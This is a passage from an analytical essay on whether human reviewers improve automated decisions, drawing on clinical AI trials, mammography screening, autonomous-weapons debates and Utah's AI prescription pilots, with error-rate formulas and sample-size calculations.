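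The requirement can also shift blame to the reviewer, who may become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but the chief and the companies had chosen to rely on that system, which would have been unwise however careful the investigators were.

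Green's argument is strongest against using review to excuse the use of dangerous software. Software that is too dangerous to use without a reviewer is still too dangerous if the reviewer can't make it safe. But even a poor safeguard can have some value. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study correctly scored almost half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare program in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Reviewers can also introduce errors, and whether they prevent more than they introduce probably varies by system.

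Green would make agencies prove that human review works rather than assume it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm, that this algorithm is trustworthy, and that any human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use the software. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

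Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would have people decide without it. Reading a routine scan might belong in the first group, and judging whether a strike is proportionate might belong in the second.

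A hospital could adopt most of this easily, because testing whether doctors catch planted errors takes only a few dozen of them and some old scans. Public approval would be harder for an army, because if it published how often its officers miss the software's errors, and which ones they miss, the enemy would learn how to deceive them. A parliamentary committee could examine the results in private, but outsiders would then have to trust the committee.

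### What could make review work better

Most experiments tested people with ordinary software and little support, so better conditions might produce better reviewers. The best evidence is for changes to the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

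The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. It therefore gave doctors some of the independent information a reviewer needs and showed them which recommendations to check more closely. It would fail if all the models made the same mistake. A doctor who saw a green light on a wrong recommendation might be less likely to catch the error than one who saw no light.

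Another method is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. It should help with the cancers that the British readers hardly looked at, since the readers would have to search the whole image first. But it takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. It is also unreliable when reviewers have little information, since the people in Holbrook's experiment had already chosen an answer and still gave it up.

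According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch also suggests measures such as showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. These are reasonable ideas, but accountability could backfire if staff have to explain only their disagreements with the system, because agreeing will then be easier. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override the algorithm.

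Training may help less than one would expect. A 20-hour course didn't protect the Pakistani doctors from the AI's errors, though the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. The doctors in the traffic-light trial had also been trained, and the extra cues still improved their scores. Training may be more useful if it covers how a particular system fails. A doctor who knows that a program often overlooks recent ulcers can ask about them, but a doctor warned only that AI makes mistakes won't know where to look.

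Limiting reviewers' workload is necessary, but it isn't enough to ensure that they catch errors. If a program proposes 200 renewals a day and a proper check takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 10 hours, which is more than one doctor can do in a normal working day. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and accepted many wrong recommendations. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at independent evidence. In the Spanish study, consultations with the AI assistant took 10.7% longer, so an institution can't assume that adding AI will free up the time needed to check it.

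Institutions can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose a renewal program makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day. The doctor will see a real error about once every 20 working days, which makes it easy to stop looking. If the clinic adds one false case a day for 60 working days and the doctor catches 36 of them, the clinic can estimate that reviews stop about 60% of errors of that kind.

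The experiments with radiologists and language models show that planted errors can reveal weaknesses in review. They don't show that planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful, though this seems likely, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the tests. The clinic also needs a reliable way to cancel each false case before it reaches the pharmacy. An army would have to be even more careful with a false target, and might run the tests only in exercises.

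## When a human reviewer makes the results worse

Tests with planted errors measure how many of a machine's mistakes a reviewer catches, but not how many of its correct outputs the reviewer overturns. A doctor who blocks dangerous renewals may also block safe ones. Even Gaube and colleagues, who want effective human oversight, accept that it can introduce its own errors and biases. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, letting that person overrule it could harm more patients than it protects.

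Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer misses some of the machine's errors, which leaves an error rate of e(1 − d), and spoils some of its correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. So:

error rate with review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this total is lower than e, which happens when the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil (e × d > (1 − e) × f).

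Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns only 1% of its correct outputs:

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.99% | 1.49% |

This reviewer greatly improves the results of a poor machine, barely changes those of a good one, and makes those of a very good one about 50% worse, because a very good machine leaves few errors to correct and many correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. To improve on a machine with a 1% error rate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of its errors or overturn fewer correct outputs.

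Real reviewers may correct far fewer than half of the errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. When the AI showed a wrong diagnosis, they gave the right one in only 26 of 120 readings, or 21.7%. A reviewer who caught that share of errors and overturned 1% of correct outputs would improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 4.4% of the time.

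The three numbers also affect each other. As a machine improves, its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so *d* may fall. Reviewers who trust it more will overturn fewer correct outputs, so *f* may fall too. A hospital therefore can't measure its reviewers once and assume the result will hold for the next version of the software.

### Severity and delay

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a fatal overdose is much worse than a day without a tablet. One solution is to weight errors by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, expanded in 2026), a test of medical AI, counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. The researchers chose these weights partly because the ranking of AI models stayed stable under them, so the weights don't measure how much patients suffer.

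Suppose software with a 1% error rate handles 10,000 renewals, and the reviewer from the table checks them. The reviewer corrects 50 errors but wrongly refuses 99 renewals, so review adds 49 errors overall. But if each corrected error would have caused moderate harm and each wrongful refusal causes mild harm, review prevents 400 points of harm and causes 99, so it is clearly worthwhile by this measure.

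Delay could reverse the result again. If waiting for the reviewer caused mild harm to 310 of the 10,000 patients, that harm would outweigh the remaining benefit of 301 points. Even a delay that hardly affects each patient can do a lot of harm in total, because everyone has to wait, including the vast majority whose prescriptions were fine. Review is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than wrongly overturned outputs and delay cause together.

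Wu and colleagues also estimated the harm of doing nothing in cases where family doctors and other generalists had asked specialists for advice. Inaction risked severe harm in 37% of these cases, while following an AI model's advice without checks risked it in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model. A short wait for a reviewer is much less dangerous than no treatment, but the comparison matters for patients who might otherwise wait months for a specialist.

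### People and machines against machines alone

Many studies compare how well people do with and without AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), for example, radiologists' average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% when they had AI assistance. This suggests that the AI helped the radiologists slightly, but whether the radiologists helped the AI depends on how accurate the AI is on its own.

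*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tests with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

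The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but when the people were better, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

Whether a human reviewer improves the results may depend on how good that person is at the task. In one study in the analysis, other researchers had people identify fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right about 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust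 the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in case-by-case review. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, most used artificial tasks, and their results varied greatly. The standard of comparison is also high, because an institution may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. The analysis is good evidence that adding a person doesn't reliably improve the results of a machine that outperforms that person, but it can't show what will happen in a particular hospital.

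### Doctors and language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This result is weaker evidence against human review than it seems, because the doctors had to decide what to ask GPT-4 rather than approve or reject its finished answers. The researchers gave it each complete case with a carefully developed prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. Goh and colleagues also warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of diagnosing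 a real patient.

Designing the AI to collaborate with doctors can close much of the gap between their scores and its own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and explained where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 90%. Its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that the doctors improved on it.

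Wu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 doctors in April 2026. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved their plans, but doctors with AI still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did in those conversations, because they knew things the model had missed.

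Specialists can also disregard a machine that is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for a dangerously narrow heart valve. The software identified all 100 severe cases among 200 heart scans, but the five cardiologists didn't diagnose the condition more often with it than without it. They did send more patients for further tests when they used it, which might have led to the right diagnosis later. The study lists an AI company, Echo IQ, among its affiliations.

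Other results are less clear or more favourable to human review. In the Spanish study of simulated consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with the AI assistant and the assistant alone. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who checked an AI's detection of brief awakenings during sleep. They usually did no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings, but often did better on the overall counts that matter for diagnosis. Whether a reviewer helps can therefore depend on which errors one measures.

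*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found that doctors using AI didn't consistently do better than AI alone. It describes the evidence as highly uncertain, and some of its averages combine only two studies. These trials give good reason to doubt that a doctor's approval always makes a strong model safer, but much weaker grounds for removing the doctor, because most of them used written cases, simulated patients or stored scans.

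### Errors that doctor and machine share

A reviewer can correct a machine's errors only in cases the reviewer gets right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) therefore proposes that hospitals test doctors and a model separately on the same cases before adopting the model. In its hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The doctor's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%.

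A doctor who overruled the model in every disagreement would correct 60 errors and add 80, raising the error rate from the model's 7.5% to the doctor's own 9.5%. Always deferring to the model would keep the rate at 7.5%. To improve on the model, the doctor must decide more than 80 of the 140 disagreements correctly, or about 57%. Even perfect judgement about whom to trust would leave the 15 cases in which both were wrong.

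The lung pathology trial shows how common shared errors can be. In 93 of the 120 readings with a wrong AI diagnosis, the pathologist gave that same diagnosis. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 changed from right to wrong. Reminding pathologists to be sceptical of the AI might have prevented some of the 12 errors, but it probably wouldn't have helped much with the other 81.

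Amoei and colleagues propose that doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that disagreements go to a second doctor. The model also has to produce its answer without seeing the doctor's. In a sample of cases from Everett's trial, the AI listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI had copied the doctor's mistake.

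Measuring how often a model and doctors are wrong on the same cases takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this happens more than 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. With the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the doctors' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small clinic couldn't run such an audit alone, though several clinics might pool their records.

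### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. People may take the trial as evidence that AI can replace radiologists.

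Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with AI support and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the results were good enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

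But the AI never worked alone. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The trial therefore supports replacing the second radiologist for most scans, but it can't show what would happen without the first. That radiologist may have dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, or missed cancers it had marked.

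Researchers could test AI alone by adding a group of women in which no radiologist reads the lowest-risk scans. The trial would have to be very large, because cancers that appear between screenings are rare. It would also have to include several countries, because *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that the accuracy of AI working alone varies widely between studies. The review concludes that the evidence for replacing radiologists does not yet exist.

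### Arkin's case for machines in war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument about war. He thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if they still made mistakes. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a person is armed. It doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier could. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

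Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a part of the software that blocks any attack the rules forbid. If it worked, a frightened soldier who overrode it could commit a war crime. But letting the soldier only veto attacks is much less dangerous for civilians. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on the wrong people. A reviewer who vetoed half of the wrong strikes and 1% of the right ones would prevent 25 wrongful strikes and let about 10 lawful targets escape. Those targets might go on to kill someone, but the vetoes wouldn't directly kill any civilians.

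Plenty of evidence shows that people make terrible targeting decisions. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by the robotics professor and former fighter pilot Missy Cummings, describes how American pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

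Human Rights Watch objects that machines can't reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, especially when fighters wear no uniform or try to surrender. Such mistakes would also defeat the ethical governor, because a rule against shooting civilians is useless if the software has classified them as soldiers. Dombrovszki replies that driving through a busy city, where people break the rules and a police officer may overrule the traffic lights, is no easier for a machine. But soldiers often disguise themselves to fool a weapon, a problem that cars don't usually face with pedestrians.

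Cummings separates fixed targets from moving ones. A missile can hit a well-mapped bridge more reliably than a stressed pilot can, but it will also hit a school if someone has mislabelled it as a military site. In 2019, Cummings thought image recognition was far too unreliable for moving targets, citing software that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side. Image recognition has improved since then, but that alone does not show that it now makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in battle.

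Arkin's argument also compares a hypothetical machine with real soldiers. To test it, researchers would need to know how often soldiers and autonomous weapons attack the wrong people and miss lawful targets in similar conditions. No army has published such a comparison. Dombrovszki accepts that whether autonomous weapons would reduce unnecessary deaths is an empirical question. For now, Arkin's argument justifies testing whether these weapons perform better than soldiers, but not removing the soldiers' veto.

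Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues without such data that last-minute vetoes are least reliable in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked an attack to a white van, and soldiers see one approaching. If they can judge the van by its route or behaviour, engineers could in principle program software to use the same clues. If the situation is too unusual for the software, a soldier under extreme pressure may do no better. Santoro proposes that people decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, then monitor the system for signs of a general failure.

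This is convincing when the soldier knows no more than the machine. But a soldier may have just heard on the radio that the van is carrying medicine, in which case a veto could save lives. People can also recognise that a situation is strange and hold their fire, whereas software may classify an unfamiliar object with high confidence.

### When there is no time to review

In some kinds of defence, even a reviewer with perfect judgement is too slow to help. Cummings notes that a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 250 metres per second, arrives in 0.4 seconds. If the tank's protection system had to wait for approval, it would never intercept such a grenade. The requirement would block every correct interception, so *f* in the formula would be 100%.

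With longer-range weapons, the number arriving at once can matter as much as their speed. Suppose a rocket takes 20 seconds to reach a town. The defence system needs five seconds to detect and classify it, and the interceptor needs eight seconds to reach it. That leaves seven seconds for a person to decide, which may be enough for a quick check. But if 20 rockets arrive together, one operator has 0.35 seconds for each.

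The need for speed doesn't justify removing people from every air defence system. In 2003, for example, nearly everything in the sky around the Patriot crews was friendly. A system could intercept automatically during a barrage and require approval at quieter times, as long as someone has decided in advance when to switch. Commanders may also create the time pressure themselves. An army that sends a loitering munition to look for tanks, unlike a town under rocket fire, could often wait for better information.

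### Which conclusions survive

If the purpose of oversight is to prevent harm, this objection refutes the strongest conclusion, that a person must approve every decision. That rule would require review even when review increased harm or nobody could respond in time. Some systems may still need approval for each output, such as prescribing software that makes many dangerous errors that doctors reliably catch. The dignity argument could also justify requiring a human decision, because it doesn't depend on whether the human or the system is more accurate.

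The conclusion that a person must be able to intervene is only partly right. It fails for a system that has to act within half a second. When there is more time, staff can have the power to stop a system without second-guessing each output. If they stop it only when there are signs of a general failure, they will overturn few correct outputs but miss many isolated errors.

The case for removing reviewers is compatible with the weakest conclusion, that an institution must oversee the system as a whole. It even depends on that conclusion, because someone has to measure the machine's error rate to know that it is 1%. The measurement can also go out of date. If a new virus or a new kind of decoy raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the reviewer in the table would stop making the results worse and start preventing about four errors in every 100 cases. A hospital or army that had removed its reviewers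 would need someone to notice the change and bring them back.

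## Oversight without a person at each decision

A hospital or army that removes its reviewers can still control a system by testing it before relying on it, limiting where people use it, releasing it in stages, checking samples of its decisions, monitoring it for changes and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. These measures take much less work than checking every output, because one test or restriction affects thousands of decisions. But many of them can't stop an individual error, which may take effect before anyone sees it.

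### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often without symptoms until the patient starts to lose sight. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, software that detects this damage without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

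Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues had tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and had only a few hours' training. The researchers locked the software and set its accuracy targets in advance. An independent centre then used more detailed images, taken by professional photographers, to judge who had the disease.

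Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software found 173 of them (87%). It also correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). The trial tested the staff, camera and software together under the conditions in which clinics would use them, which is much more informative than running software on stored photographs. Regulators still limited the software's use. It isn't meant for pregnant patients, for example, because their eye disease can get worse rapidly.

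One accuracy figure doesn't settle how useful such a test is. In a Dutch study published in the same year as the trial, IDx-DR found 91% of cases under one definition of serious eye disease but only 68% under another. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had the test, but only 22% of the others saw a specialist within six months. A test that misses one case in eight can therefore find far more disease than a referral does when most patients don't follow up on it.

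### Utah's three phases

Utah, by contrast, is collecting much of its evidence on Doctronic while patients are already using the software. Under the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, a doctor reviews the prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision after the software has made it. After that, doctors check between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

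The pilot's original agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients in total, though many accounts, including law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describe it as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Because the software covers about 190 medicines, the original threshold could have meant little more than one reviewed case per medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 filled prescriptions within a medication group, as well as the office's approval, before that group can advance.

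The change is a clear improvement, because success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the software can handle blood thinners. The original agreement has a second weakness, which is that it lists how often the software agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

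### What the software may not decide

Utah bars Doctronic's software from renewing prescriptions for controlled drugs, starting a treatment, or changing a dose. The software must pass a case to a doctor if the patient's answers conflict or suggest that the drug is causing a problem. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and a label tells pharmacists that an AI system issued the renewal. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

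These safeguards depend on the software having the right information. Its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have, as researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood test results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. A patient's kidneys may have weakened enough to make the usual dose of a diabetes drug unsafe, and this may not be apparent from the database or from what the patient reports.

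The office considered requiring patients to either share their medical records or accept a free video appointment. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and record why they refuse. One reason was that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people who most need the service. The office also noted that doctors often renew prescriptions without studying recent tests, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on a patient's dispensing history.

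The memo concedes that the comparison with pharmacists is imperfect, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face. It also argues that missing records matter less because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to accept because the list in the signed agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic, both require blood tests for safe use.

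The office's proposals for riskier drugs are more convincing. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. This could catch many patients with a bleeding ulcer, even if they didn't know they had one. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

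### The first results

In the pilot's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew, which made up 72% of cases. TechTarget reports that the software passed the other 28% to a doctor, and that the doctors judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly:

| | Doctor saw a reason for caution | Doctor saw no such reason |
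|---|---|---|
| Software escalated the case | 19 | 9 |
| Software recommended renewal | 6 | 66 |

The doctors saw a reason for caution in about 25 of every 100 cases, and the software escalated 19 of those, or about three-quarters, which is lower than the 91% figure. Most renewals are straightforward, so a program that approved every request without asking a question would have matched the doctors about three-quarters of the time. The office reasonably welcomes overcaution in a new system, but the six cases the software would have renewed too readily matter more than the nine it escalated unnecessarily.

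More recent figures come from state records that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Nonalgorithmic reports that people made 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says its software agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. That would be more than 2% of the renewals reviewed if the reviews covered every completed renewal, and a higher share if they covered only some.

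### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

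The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. It adds that the software must prove consistently safe before the next phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if the software misses its safety benchmarks.

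The state's answer is a good one to the worry that the software was endangering patients in April, but the board was also concerned about what would happen once the software worked without a doctor's approval. Whether the answer covers that concern depends on how much the first phase can prove.

### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The software may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the probability of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

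(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

With 250 reviews, *p* is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate could be much lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show that. If the software then handled 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors a year.

Doctors would need to complete about 3,000 reviews without finding a serious error to rule out a serious error rate above 0.1%. If they found one, they would need about 4,700 reviews in total. In the second phase of the Utah pilot, 1,250 clean reviews would rule out a rate above 0.24%. But the monthly samples would add little at the current scale. People made about 260 requests a month between January and September, so a 10% sample would add 26 reviews a month, and it would take more than five years to get from 1,250 reviews to 3,000.

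The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean reviews are compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%. A clinic could plant errors to estimate how many the doctors miss, but without such a test it can't know how much to trust a clean record.

Chance also affects whether software meets a minimum agreement rate. To get above 98% agreement in 250 cases, Legion's software can have at most four disagreements with doctors. Software that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. The second test, which has 1,000 cases and a stricter threshold, would almost certainly catch the problem, but the prescriptions in that test go out before they are reviewed.

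Counting each medication group separately makes the evidence stronger but slower to collect. The signed agreement lists medicines in at least nine classes. If the state uses these classes as its groups, completing the first phase for all of them would take at least 2,250 filled prescriptions, or 250 per group. If only the renewals that the AI completed count, at most two groups could have reached 250 by September.

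### Agreement and patients' health

The reviews measure whether doctors agree with the software, not whether patients stay well. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, because no software could be expected to match every doctor when doctors differ among themselves. But the doctors in the five-month results worked from information the AI had gathered, so if a patient didn't mention an ulcer, the doctor could agree with the AI and the patient might still end up in hospital.

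Disagreement with the software doesn't prove that it was wrong, either. A doctor who asks for a blood test before renewing a prescription may be sensibly careful, or may leave the patient without medicine for a week only to confirm that nothing has changed.

To find out which approach is better for patients, researchers would have to follow them for several months and count bleeds, hospital admissions and missed doses. People who choose to renew a prescription with a chatbot may be younger or healthier than those who see a doctor, so the fairest method would be to assign eligible patients at random to a chatbot or a doctor, as Wolf and colleagues did with the eye test.

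Such a trial would have to be large, because serious harm from a routine renewal is rare. If 0.1% of patients normally had a serious bleed within three months, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the software doubled the risk. Utah alone would take many years to reach that number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy plans to measure most benefits in later phases, after it has more evidence on safety, so the state can't yet weigh benefits against harms.

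### Patients whom a sample misses

Even a large random sample may include very few of the patients most at risk. Suppose 1% of people who request renewals take a blood thinner and have recently developed an ulcer. A random review of 250 cases would probably include two or three of them, with an 8% chance of including none. The software could get every one of these cases wrong and still have an excellent overall score.

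A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such patients. Even if the software made no errors with them, its error rate in that group could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 of these patients, or about 30,000 reviews if the doctors picked cases at random.

Reviewing takes much less work when the cases are chosen deliberately. Doctors could check every renewal of a blood thinner and only a few renewals of allergy tablets. Testers could also invent cases with unusual combinations of drugs and illnesses before the software is released. Deliberate selection also helps with groups that software often treats unfairly. A hospital with few Black patients, for example, would have to review a larger share of those patients' cases to find out whether the software makes more errors with them.

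Invented test cases can't replace real patients, because the people who write them have to think of the danger first. Nobody is likely to write one about an interaction that doctors haven't discovered yet.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah extended its experiment in October 2026 to software that can start a treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that scans a patient's face, asks about their medical history and can prescribe an acne treatment. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which runs until 500 patients have used the app, a doctor reviews each case after the prescription goes out. After that, doctors review a 10% sample of cases each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

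Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval before it can advance. The adverse-event requirement is a weak test here. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so 100 patients would probably have no serious adverse events even if the software often chose the wrong cream.

The better protection is that the software can't prescribe anything very dangerous. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The pilot also excludes children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. With these limits, a fairly small trial can be enough to justify the next stage, because any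 errors the trial missed would mostly cause redness or wasted money.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before it got approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that independent evaluators will test whether products meet the state's requirements. Independent testing matters because a company that reports its own agreement rate has an interest in reporting a high one.

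Utah also approved AI prescription renewals from August AI and pelvic floor therapy from Expect Fitness. August AI plans to start with about 148 medicines. Nolla's app has been running since 5 October. Doctronic's first 12-month term ended that month and any extension needed the state's consent, but in mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

### Limits on a weapon that nobody can recall

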